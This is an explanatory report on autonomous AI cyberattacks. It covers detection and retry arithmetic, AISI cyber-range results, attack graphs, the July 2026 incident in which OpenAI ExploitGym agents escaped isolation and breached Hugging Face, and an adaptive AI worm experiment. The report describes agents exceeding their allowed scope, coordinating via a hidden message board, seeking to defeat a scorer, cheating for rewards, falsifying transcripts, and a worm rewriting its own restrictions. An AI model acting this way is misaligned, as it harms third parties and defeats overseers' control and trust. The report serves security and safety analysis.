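If each attempt has a 50% chance of working and a 2% chance of being detected, the agent succeeds before it is detected 96.1% of the time. At a 20% chance of detection, this falls to 66.7%. Detection matters far more when the obstacle is hard. If each attempt has only a 5% chance of working, the agent succeeds before it is detected 71.0% of the time at 2% detection and 16.7% at 20%.

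The detection rate also matters more in a long attack. If an attack path had ten obstacles, and each attempt at an obstacle had a 50% chance of success, an agent would get past all ten 67% of the time with a 2% chance of detection per attempt. With a 20% chance, it would do so only 1.7% of the time, so a defender could stop nearly every attack of this length despite missing most attempts.

An alert contributes to d only if it ends the attack. If an alarm goes off at the wholesaler on Friday night and nobody reads it until Monday, d stays at zero for the whole weekend. The value of d can also change during an attack. A system that locks an account after five wrong passwords ends that line of attack at the fifth failure, however quickly the agent guesses.

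The less realistic assumption is that attempts are independent. Two attempts by one model share the same training and often the same record, so whatever made the first one fail is likely to affect the second. Suppose a model meets two kinds of obstacle equally often, and each attempt has a 90% chance of success against one kind and 10% against the other. Its average chance per attempt is still 50%, but the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is now only 70.5%, because most retries are against obstacles that the model is bad at.

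| | Every obstacle at 50% | Half at 90%, half at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Five attempts, no detection | 96.9% | 70.5% |
| Unlimited attempts, 2% detection | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| Unlimited attempts, 20% detection | 66.7% | 53.4% |

In the extreme case, a model always solves half of the obstacles and never solves the others, so retrying adds nothing. A second model with different weaknesses might then help more than further attempts by the first. CyberScoop reports that Sysdig found evidence of several models in the JadePuffer attack, but it does not report that the operator combined them for this reason.

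A retry is more likely to succeed if the agent has understood why the last attempt failed than if it merely rewords the same idea. JadePuffer's second login was more likely to succeed than its first because the agent had used the failure to find the fault. If the chance of success rises from 20% to 40% and then 60% over three attempts, the agent has an 80.8% chance of getting through, compared with 48.8% if it stays at 20%.

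### What agents have achieved on practice networks

AISI measures these abilities on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack practice. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports the first complete solution. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, so d in the formula was zero.

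Within weeks, a later version of the same model did better, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. The earlier version had got stuck on Cooling Tower, a range with industrial equipment, but the later version solved it.

| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 runs |
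| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 runs |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 runs |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs |

With only ten runs, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself. Cooling Tower was also solved for the first time, which makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

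AISI also tracks progress on shorter, separate tasks. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

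These doubling times are less certain than they look. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the limit of its ability. AISI also caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write), which lowers the results. However, the trend doesn't depend on any one model. The estimate from before Mythos Preview stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out.

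By July, AISI had found that GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, got as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. An attacker who runs such a model privately doesn't have to get past a provider's monitoring.

The newest results come from Zero Energy, a hardened network through which the two Astra models had to find their own route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents them as evidence of rapid progress since April. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the numbers of runs and notes that an unrelated fault cut one GPT-6 Astra run short. An average success rate can mislead here, because GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have achieved little with more attempts, while the Astra models hardly needed a second one.

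GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer of the two models, was also faster. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429 per solution, according to Help Net Security, nearly three times as long and about two and a half times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions a solution in just over five hours, evidently one of the quicker runs. Even a run that short would give an alert security team most of a working day to notice the attack.

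AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better harness or a larger budget might improve them. That is reasonable for what the models can do on this network, but the results may not be a minimum for real attacks, where defenders may be watching. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also notes that many real networks may be less secure than Zero Energy.

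### How agents go wrong

Mamun and colleagues looked more closely at how runs fail. They had five models from 2025 attempt two attacks on their practice network in three modes. In the first mode, a human expert supplied the full plan. In the second, the model wrote its own plan before starting. In the third, the model received only the objective and had to explore the network. The table gives the best result in each mode.

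| Mode | Simpler attack | More complex attack |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's plan | 9 of 9 tasks (three models) | 6 of 10 tasks (two models) |
| Model's own plan | 19 of 20 tasks (Claude Opus 4.5) | 8 of 20 tasks (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Objective only | 16 of 20 tasks (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 10 of 20 tasks (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

An expert's plan clearly helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the simpler attack, which it finished in 17 minutes. When given only the objective, it worked for 199 minutes, used almost ten times as many tokens, and never reached the target file.

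The task counts don't reliably show whether an attack succeeded, because in the second and third modes the models wrote their own task lists. The run that completed 19 of 20 tasks missed one that looked essential, finding an administrator's credentials, but still got the file by another route. Sonnet completed 16 of 20, but its attack failed. The figures also come from the best of several runs, so typical performance was worse.

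One common failure was fixation. In that long Sonnet run, the model used about 260,000 tokens on 15 failed attempts to obtain one credential. In other runs, successive attempts differed only superficially and failed for the same reason. Because the retry formula assumes that attempts are independent, it greatly overestimates these agents' chances of success.

Models also acted as if they had found things they hadn't. In one run, the judge had marked the search for credentials as unsuccessful, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried on as if it had privileged access and tried an old password on a new machine. The password didn't work, and the run ended without reaching its goal. Claude similarly invented credentials in the GTG-1002 campaign.

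Some agents lost track of what they had already done and repeated steps without using the earlier output. GPT-5.1 sometimes lost its context so badly that the run stopped. Xu and colleagues class failures to maintain context separately from failures of perception, reasoning and execution. This distinction is useful because a better harness can preserve a password that the model forgot, but may do little if the model misunderstands why the password was refused.

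These failure rates are a poor guide to current agents. The models tested are about a year old, and their longest run used about 1.25 million tokens, compared with a median of 73.1 million for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. But agents may keep failing in the same ways even as the rates change. JadePuffer's agent repaired a failed login in seconds because the server rejected it, but discarding the encryption key produced no error that could have prompted a repair. ZeroFox, another security company, likewise judged after the first JadePuffer attack that agents' code was still unreliable and likely to produce extortion demands that don't work. Victims still lose their data when the extortion fails.

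Retrying also makes an agent easier to detect, because every failed login and rejected command can leave a trace. In TechTarget's *First fully agentic ransomware attack sparks readiness concerns*, Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos describes such attacks as "noisy, but fast", and argues that defenders who notice them must be able to act at once. Mamun and colleagues found that their agents left many of the traces that standard monitoring tools check for, but did not measure how often those tools would have raised an alert. The automated protection on Zero Energy's machines stopped none of the 23 completed Astra runs. Nobody was on duty there to investigate alerts, so it is still unknown how often a competent human team would detect an agent.

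## How small weaknesses combine into one attack path

An agent that can retry with little effort still needs a route to its goal. The argument's third premise is that agents can combine minor weaknesses into such a route. Defenders often don't see these routes in advance, partly because they rate weaknesses one at a time.

### Severity scores and attack graphs

Most organisations have more vulnerabilities than they can fix at once, so they must choose which to fix first. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software flaws from 0 to 10 based on how difficult they are to exploit, what access an attacker needs beforehand, and how much damage an exploit can do. A flaw that requires an account on the machine gets a lower score than a similar flaw that anyone on the internet can use.

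This makes sense for a flaw considered alone. The careless setting on the wholesaler's old server would get a lower score because an attacker must already be on the server to exploit it. But an attacker can get onto the server through its unpatched flaw, so that requirement no longer justifies the lower score. The password in the backup script and the account with too many rights would probably get no score at all, since CVSS rates flaws in products and these two weaknesses exist only at the wholesaler. Analysts can use CVSS to score a chain of flaws, but they have to notice the chain first.

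OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the Hugging Face intrusion, warning in its incident report that agents can combine "vulnerabilities, credentials, and permissions into attack paths" that people may miss when they assess each weakness separately.

An attack graph shows how weaknesses combine. Each node is a state of access, such as "can read a few folders on the old server" or "fully controls the old server". Each edge is a weakness that lets an attacker move from one state to another. An attack path is a route through the graph.

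Some steps need all of several conditions. To enter the order system, the attacker needs the backup account's password, and the account must also have rights there. The firm can block this step by removing either one. Other steps need only one of several conditions. The attacker could get a foothold through the unpatched server, a deceptive email or a stolen password, so the firm has to deal with all three. If the conditions are independent and have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of getting past a step is

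p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

when the attacker needs all of them, and

1 − (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−pₙ)

when any one is enough.

Suppose an attack path has five steps, with two weaknesses at each step, and each weakness works half the time. An attacker who tries both gets past a step 75% of the time and completes the path 23.7% of the time. The ten weaknesses form 32 different routes. If the firm fixes five weaknesses, one at each step, the attacker's chance falls to 3.1%. If it instead fixes only the two weaknesses at one step, the chance falls to zero, so fixing more weaknesses doesn't always protect the firm better.

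Defenders can rarely draw the complete graph. They would have to know about every password in every script, and they can't include flaws that nobody has discovered. Attackers don't have the complete graph either, so they have to explore.

### Five minor weaknesses in a row

Suppose the wholesaler has only one attack path, with five minor weaknesses in a row: the unpatched server, the careless setting, the password in the script, the account with too many rights, and backups of the order database that that account can erase. Suppose also that each attempt at a step succeeds half the time.

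| Attempts at each step | Chance of completing the whole path |
|---|---|
| One | 3.1% |
| Up to five, with no chance of being stopped | 85.3% |
| Unlimited, with a 2% chance of being stopped each time | 81.9% |
| Unlimited, with a 20% chance of being stopped each time | 13.2% |

The first result is 0.5⁵. For the second, the agent has a 96.9% chance of getting past each step within five attempts, so its chance of getting past all five steps is 0.969⁵, or about 0.853. The last two apply the retry formula for an attack under detection to each of the five steps. If nobody can stop the agent and it can retry without limit, it finishes in only ten attempts on average.

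The benefit of making one step harder also depends on detection. Suppose the wholesaler reduced the chance of success at one step from 50% to 5% per attempt. An agent with unlimited attempts would still complete the path 60.5% of the time if it had a 2% chance of being stopped on each attempt, but only 3.3% of the time if that chance were 20%.

These figures assume that attempts are independent, that the odds stay the same, and that a failed attempt leaves the agent where it was. They also assume that being stopped once ends the attack, and that the agent knows which step comes next. An agent would do worse than the table shows if a failed exploit crashed the server it needed, and could do better if it had several paths to choose from.

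### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is an unusually well-documented case of agents building such a path through a real company's systems. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that each require an agent to develop a working exploit for a particular vulnerability. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, without internet access.

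According to OpenAI, warning signs appeared during training in May. On 8 May an agent that couldn't reach the files it needed for its task tried to get onto the internet and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note in an internal store of software packages, asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. The next day other agents found such notes and added their own, and agents gradually came to use the store as a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and an internal team had noticed the messages and some of the forbidden access.

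On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to the package store. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the evaluation and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents carried on, and late on 4 July the volume of their activity made the package store unavailable. Responders investigating the outage discovered the administrator-level compromise. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had identified. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

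Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but this information apparently did not reach the people who could have acted on it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know at the time about the board or how significant the agents' communication was. The company now monitors its models' written reasoning more widely, and says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight, knowing which signs to look for.

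### From leaked passwords to several clusters

On 8 July agents again left their isolated environment and reached the public internet. That evening one of them started a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

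OpenAI's report gives the main steps of the attack. A worker here is a program that processes datasets for Hugging Face's users, and a cluster is a group of machines that a company manages together.

| Time (UTC) | What the agents achieved |
|---|---|
| 10 July, 09:41 | Found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Caused a production worker to disclose its settings, including credentials |
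| 11 July, 16:07 | Ran their own command on a worker for the first time |
| 11 July, evening | Ran code on more workers and took full control of at least one underlying machine |
| Around midnight | Listed about 54 clusters and systems, and gained an administrator's view of one cluster |
| 12 July, early morning | Started programs of their own in two connected clusters, at least one with control over the host machine |
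| 12 July, 22:59 | Joined Hugging Face's private company network |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Downloaded private source code |

The agents eventually ran code on 41 production workers. They went from one worker to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

For the first steps, the agents needed both accounts that could upload datasets and flaws in how Hugging Face processed those datasets. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had tried to open their own accounts, but OpenAI saw no sign that they succeeded. The leaked credentials gave them the access they needed. An attacker who already had an ordinary account presumably would not have needed those credentials.

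After that, the agents used each credential to reach places where they found more. One worker's credentials led to a tool that managed access to the clusters. Other stolen keys opened the company's private network, its cloud storage and its messaging platform. People had granted each of these permissions for an ordinary purpose, but an agent could use them one after another.

The message board made these combinations much easier. Suppose ten agents face the five-step path, and each gets one attempt at each step. If they work alone, the chance that at least one completes the path is 27.2%. If they share what they find, so that one agent's success at a step lets all of them continue, the chance rises to 99.5%. These figures assume independent attempts, which is probably too optimistic for agents that mostly run on the same model. Still, sharing clearly mattered at Hugging Face, where one agent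 found a way to make a worker disclose private data, a second reproduced it and posted the details, and hundreds of agents switched to the attack.

Some agents took on coordinating others and divided the attack into separate areas. The agents didn't always coordinate well and sometimes overwrote each other's work. They also took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the rest, which an agent working alone would have had less reason to do.

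*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which recovered about 17,600 actions the attackers took between 9 and 13 July, an average of about 163 an hour. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face said that most of these actions failed, and that agents let an attacker test more paths and replace failed ones faster.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts, though its responders later had trouble using commercial AI models to analyse the attack. The company cut off the remaining agents on 13 July, after the largest wave had ended. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents, including all the leading coordinators they had identified, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. They think an outside process ended these runs but don't know which one. The drop in activity therefore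 isn't good evidence that Hugging Face's defences had contained the attack.

OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. By then, agents had also gained administrative access to parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. Agents running a different internal model had found material that earlier agents left behind and used it to regain access that OpenAI's responders hadn't known about. OpenAI says the attacks on its infrastructure did not contribute to the Hugging Face compromise.

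### Impossible tasks and the agents' motives

Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. They had instructions to use one specified vulnerability for each task, and many were working on tasks that may have been impossible.

OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The 198 tasks aren't necessarily all impossible, since a better model might solve some. Wijk and colleagues cite a higher estimate from the benchmark's developers, who think 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

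Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them work for longer. Hard tasks tend to take longer, so the effects of difficulty and working time are hard to separate. An agent that runs out of legitimate ideas with plenty of time left can look for illegitimate ones.

Training made this more likely. The research model that drove most of the intrusion was trained in ways that encouraged persistence and collaboration with other agents. Some agents had also earned rewards for cheating during training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it broke into the place that held the original, copied it, and received a reward. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised probing became more common during training runs that contributed to the incident.

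The three organisations agree that the agents were trying to do well on a test, but differ on what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which describes the entire intrusion as an attempt to steal the test solutions. OpenAI similarly says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

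| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Records of the attackers' actions | Internal logs, plus the models' reasoning in training and testing | About 1,300 agent transcripts and the message board |
| Period of main interest | 9–13 July | April to July | 7–13 July |
| Models | Unknown on 16 July, later a combination of OpenAI models | Mostly an internal research model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol | About 95% research model and 5% GPT-5.6 Sol |
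| Working credentials found on 10 July | No figure in the first disclosure | 14 | Two, according to the account of the first discovery |
| Main motive | Steal solutions | Find solutions | Learn about the scorer |

Wijk and colleagues have the best evidence on motive because they could read the agents' reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to infer the motive from actions. They also found that the agents could already produce the correct answer code for any task. But the agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, so instead of just submitting the codes, hundreds of them apparently attacked another company to get around that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

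But the two explanations overlap. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. They found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for around 60%, and solutions or records for roughly 30%. The three researchers did not have time to check these classifications in detail. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of their analysis, even though agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

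The researchers' investigation had other limits. They spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine, supplied the data and could remove confidential material from their report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The agents had falsified small passages in about 7% of the transcripts. The researchers did not set out to confirm OpenAI's own report, so agreement between the two accounts isn't always independent confirmation.

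Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious, but a lack of malice does not mean that the agents misunderstood what they were doing. In the transcripts, one agent reasoned that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. This contradicts Fortune's suggestion that the models may not even have considered their work cheating.

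Some agents held back. One refused to join, and another avoided an action that could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied. But ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that had tried.

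### What the agents did not damage

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the attackers tampered with public, user-facing models, datasets or applications. The company also checked the software packages it publishes and found them clean. Agents changed a private code repository and proposed adding the change to the main version, but nobody accepted it and it never reached Hugging Face's live service.

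OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or product availability. The agents broke into a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing provider, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal says its own platform remained secure. The agents also used an account at another storage provider, which OpenAI doesn't name, but the company found no evidence of effects beyond that account.

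The compromise was still serious. The agents downloaded four private code repositories, read private datasets and collected credentials for many of Hugging Face's services. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a finding of no harm covers only what investigators could check. The agents may have had the access to alter a package even if nobody released an altered one, and some data may have been taken even if the available logs show no large theft.

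The clearest disruption in the published accounts is the package store's accidental outage on 4 July, a week before the compromise of Hugging Face. The outage affected OpenAI's researchers rather than the public. The agents later obtained enough access at Hugging Face to do much more damage, but they had no reason to. The intrusion therefore shows how far agents can get, but it provides little evidence of how well Hugging Face's service would have withstood an attempt to shut it down.

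### The missing safeguards

OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally stop its models from carrying out dangerous cyber tasks, to measure the models' full abilities. The agents also ran without the standing instructions OpenAI gives models in its products and without the automatic reviewer that can block risky actions.

In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its products' standing instructions and harness could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI was testing its own safeguards. They suggest that the same models would be much less likely to behave this way in an ordinary product, but they are less reassuring about criminals who run open models.

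### New capability or ordinary misconfiguration?

OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorisation, and says that the agents broke into "hardened production environments". SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* emphasises familiar failures more. It says that the agents used old techniques with new speed and autonomy, and that once they could run code, they relied mostly on exposed service credentials.

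SANS is largely right about the later steps. The agents got from workers to clusters mainly by using credentials and permissions that were within reach. OpenAI's report describes an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol that obtained credentials from a different worker, but they only let it read information about that machine and the programs on it. The system blocked it when it tried to look further, so tighter permissions stopped it at a point where other agents had found a way through.

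The start of the path is harder to blame on carelessness. Agents found and used previously unknown vulnerabilities in Artifactory, the widely used software that runs OpenAI's package store. Installing updates promptly would not have helped against these zero-days, though OpenAI could still have limited what an attacker would gain from them. Willison (2026) points out that the release notes for a new version credit OpenAI with finding eight separate vulnerabilities, but the agents may not have found all eight during the incident, because OpenAI also used its models to search for flaws afterwards.

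The flaws in Hugging Face's dataset processing fall in between. They were in the company's own systems, so there was no supplier's patch to install. Anyone running a service that processes files from strangers has reason to expect hostile ones, but the agents still had to discover what these files could make the workers do.

Elastic, which sells security software, also calls the attack path familiar and says its detection rules already cover this kind of behaviour. Even if they do, its customers might not have stopped the attack, because a rule can raise an alert that nobody acts on, as happened at OpenAI on 27 June. Hugging Face's system flagged the compromise, which took place largely over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that its earlier response was slower.

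The strongest evidence of a new capability is how much the agents searched. They worked through thousands of dead ends without anyone directing the attack, averaging nearly three recorded actions a minute for four and a half days. Human intruders also chain credentials together, and a skilled team might have followed the same route, but it would have had to pay people to do that searching.

The intrusion may have been expensive. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets that let them run for days, and neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators have published what the computing cost. A criminal group might not be able to afford a search on that scale, but it might not need one if its target had left shorter attack paths open.

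## How an adaptive attack spreads from machine to machine

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on computers OpenAI was paying for, and many of them stopped at once when something ended their runs there. A worm that carries its own model to each new machine can't be shut down centrally like this. The argument's fourth premise is that access can spread to many machines or reach one that many depend on. Worms are the main way it spreads to many. Some worms infect a handful of machines and die out, while others keep growing. Researchers explain the difference using a measure from the study of epidemics.

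### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further machines that one infected machine infects. In its simplest form,

R = contacts × share of machines exploitable × success rate

Contacts are the machines that an infected machine can reach and tries to attack. The share exploitable is the fraction of contacts with a weakness the worm can use. The success rate is how often the worm breaks into an exploitable machine and starts a working copy of itself.

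If R is 2, one infected machine leads to two more, then four, then eight, and the nth generation has Rⁿ machines on average. If R is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last, and the outbreak dies out after infecting an average of 1/(1−R) machines, including the first.

The table compares a fixed worm with an adaptive one. The contacts, the shares and the fixed worm's success rate are invented. The adaptive worm's success rate, about 39%, is the product of two rates measured in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026): 44% for each attempt to break in and 88% for copying itself afterwards.

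| Worm | Contacts | Share exploitable | Success rate | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10 | 5% | 90% | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 10 | 40% | 39% | 1.55 |
| Adaptive, with half the contacts | 5 | 40% | 39% | 0.77 |

The fixed worm is much more reliable against a machine it can exploit, but it infects fewer than two machines on average before it dies out. The adaptive worm fails more often than it succeeds, but it still spreads because it can exploit eight times as many machines. Its tenth generation would have about 79 machines on average. If each copy could reach only five machines instead of ten, the outbreak would end after four or five machines on average.

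These are averages, and an outbreak can die out by chance even when R is above 1. If the adaptive worm starts from one machine and its ten attacks are independent, it has about a 34% chance of dying out. An attacker can nearly eliminate this risk by starting from ten machines.

R also doesn't measure how quickly an attack spreads. At an R of 1.55, the number of new infections doubles every 1.6 generations, which could be every few minutes or every few weeks, depending on how long a copy takes to infect the next machine.

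### Why variety and patches limit a fixed worm

A fixed worm can exploit only the flaws its author prepared for, so it spreads only among machines that have them. If a company's computers run five different systems and the worm has an exploit for one, it can't infect computers running the other four. As owners patch the flaw it uses, the share of exploitable machines falls towards zero, and R falls with it.

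One patch does much less against an adaptive worm. Suppose owners patch the fixed worm's flaw on 5% of machines, and half of those machines have another weakness the adaptive worm can use. The share of machines it can exploit drops from 40% to 37.5%, and its R drops from 1.55 to 1.45. To bring R below 1, defenders would have to get that share under 26%, which means fixing every usable weakness on more than a third of the exploitable machines. In The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*, Nicolas Papernot, who led the research by Guan and colleagues, says defenders now have to anticipate all the weaknesses a device might have, including reused passwords and badly configured databases, which no software update will fix.

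But the table gives both worms the same number of contacts, which favors the adaptive worm. A fixed worm doesn't have to study its targets, so it can attack thousands of machines while an adaptive worm is still examining one. With a 5% share and a 90% success rate, the fixed worm needs only 23 contacts for R to pass 1. A patch also protects only the machines that have it installed. In 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya spread through a flaw whose patch had been available for months.

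A single average can also hide the way an outbreak keeps going. Suppose an infected laptop infects 0.5 other laptops and 0.2 servers on average, while an infected server infects 0.5 other servers and 1.8 laptops. Neither group could sustain the worm alone. Together they can, because laptops occasionally infect a server and each server then infects many laptops. The combined reproduction number is the largest eigenvalue of the table of these four rates:

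0.5 + √(0.2 × 1.8) = 1.1

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives a similar example, in which two classes that are each below 1 reach 1.092 together. A defender who measured spread only within each class would conclude that neither outbreak could last. Isolation and measures against persistence bring the combined figure down to 0.381.

### An AI-driven worm on a test network

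In 2025 AISI researchers tested five leading models on 86 tasks related to self-replication and found that the models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves, though they could do many of the steps and were improving quickly. Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, studied whether a much smaller model could drive a working worm.

They used a freely downloadable model from 2025 without training it further. It runs on a single GPU (the type of chip that does most AI computing) with 80 gigabytes of memory. Small models tend to lose track of long tasks and repeat failed ideas, so the harness splits the attack into phases, checks that each has succeeded before starting the next, and makes the model change its approach after repeated failures. The harness also supplies reference material on known weaknesses. Guan and colleagues think small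 models lack knowledge more than judgement, and that a harness can make up for much of this.

The test network had 33 virtual machines that imitated servers, workstations and small connected devices, running various versions of Linux and Windows. The researchers planted at least one weakness on each one. Some were catalogued software flaws that criminals have used in real attacks, and others were ordinary mistakes such as default passwords. In each of 15 runs, the worm started from one machine with no knowledge of the network and spread for seven days without human help.

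| Result | Average per run | Share of the 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities correctly identified | 31.3 | – |
| Machines exploited, with full control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Machines reached by a copy of the worm | 20.4 | 62% |

The worm exploited 23.1 of the network's 33 machines, or 70%. The paper gives the figure as "73.8% of the network", which TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats, but that percentage is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified. It isn't directly comparable with the paper's 61.8% figure for copies, which is a share of all 33 machines.

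A worm that failed in 56% of its attempts could still take over 70% of the machines because other copies tried again where one had failed. The earlier example gave each copy only one attempt per machine. If retries raise the success rate to 62%, the share of machines that copies eventually reached, R rises from 1.55 to 2.47. Halving the contacts then lowers R to 1.24, so the outbreak still grows. This estimate probably overstates the worm's spread, since several copies may have worked on the same machine. Still, a limit on contacts that stops a worm with one attempt per machine may not stop one that retries.

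Growth slowed towards the end of the runs, partly because the remaining machines were the difficult ones. Retrying had limits because all the copies used the same model, so a machine that one copy failed to break into was likely to be hard for the next.

In 66% of failed exploitation attempts, the model found the right weakness and chose a suitable technique but wrote faulty code. In another 25%, it knew the kind of weakness but couldn't find where on the machine it was. Models have been getting better at writing code, so the 44% success rate for exploitation is likely to rise. The 88% success rate for copying depended partly on tools the researchers wrote. These did the routine parts of installation and left the model to deal with problems, so this part of the worm is closer to fixed malware.

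The researchers also included three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%), using published information that the harness supplied. For two of the three flaws, this information included public instructions for exploiting them. The result shows that a worm can use new instructions without retraining, but not that it can discover a flaw or work out an exploit from an announcement alone. A human author could add the same exploit to a fixed worm, but would have to write and test it first.

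Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) reports that the worm sometimes rewrote its own program, including built-in restrictions, when these got in its way. The researchers had expected that they couldn't trust anything the worm controlled, so they kept it inside the test network with barriers outside the virtual machines and checked each reported infection independently instead of relying on the worm's logs.

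### How far the results carry over to real networks

Every machine on the network was vulnerable, so the experiment is little help in estimating what share of machines such a worm could exploit elsewhere. The 40% in the earlier example could be far too high for a well-run company and too low for a neglected one. The network was also flat, so every machine could reach every other, and it had no antivirus software, active firewall or defenders. In TechTarget, Trevor Horwitz of the security company TrustNet argues that real networks are "messy", with old systems, inconsistent settings and security tools that would slow a worm down. He's probably right about the tools, but an adaptive worm would also find weaknesses to exploit in old systems and inconsistent settings.

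The results don't give a reproduction number for a larger network either. On average, 21.4 machines were infected, including the one where the worm started. Together they caused 20.4 new infections, or slightly less than one each. Any outbreak that starts from one machine and runs out of targets will end with an average below 1, however fast it grew at first. The early part of the spread would be more informative, but Guan and colleagues describe it as linear. With a reproduction number well above 1 and plenty of targets, the spread should have accelerated.

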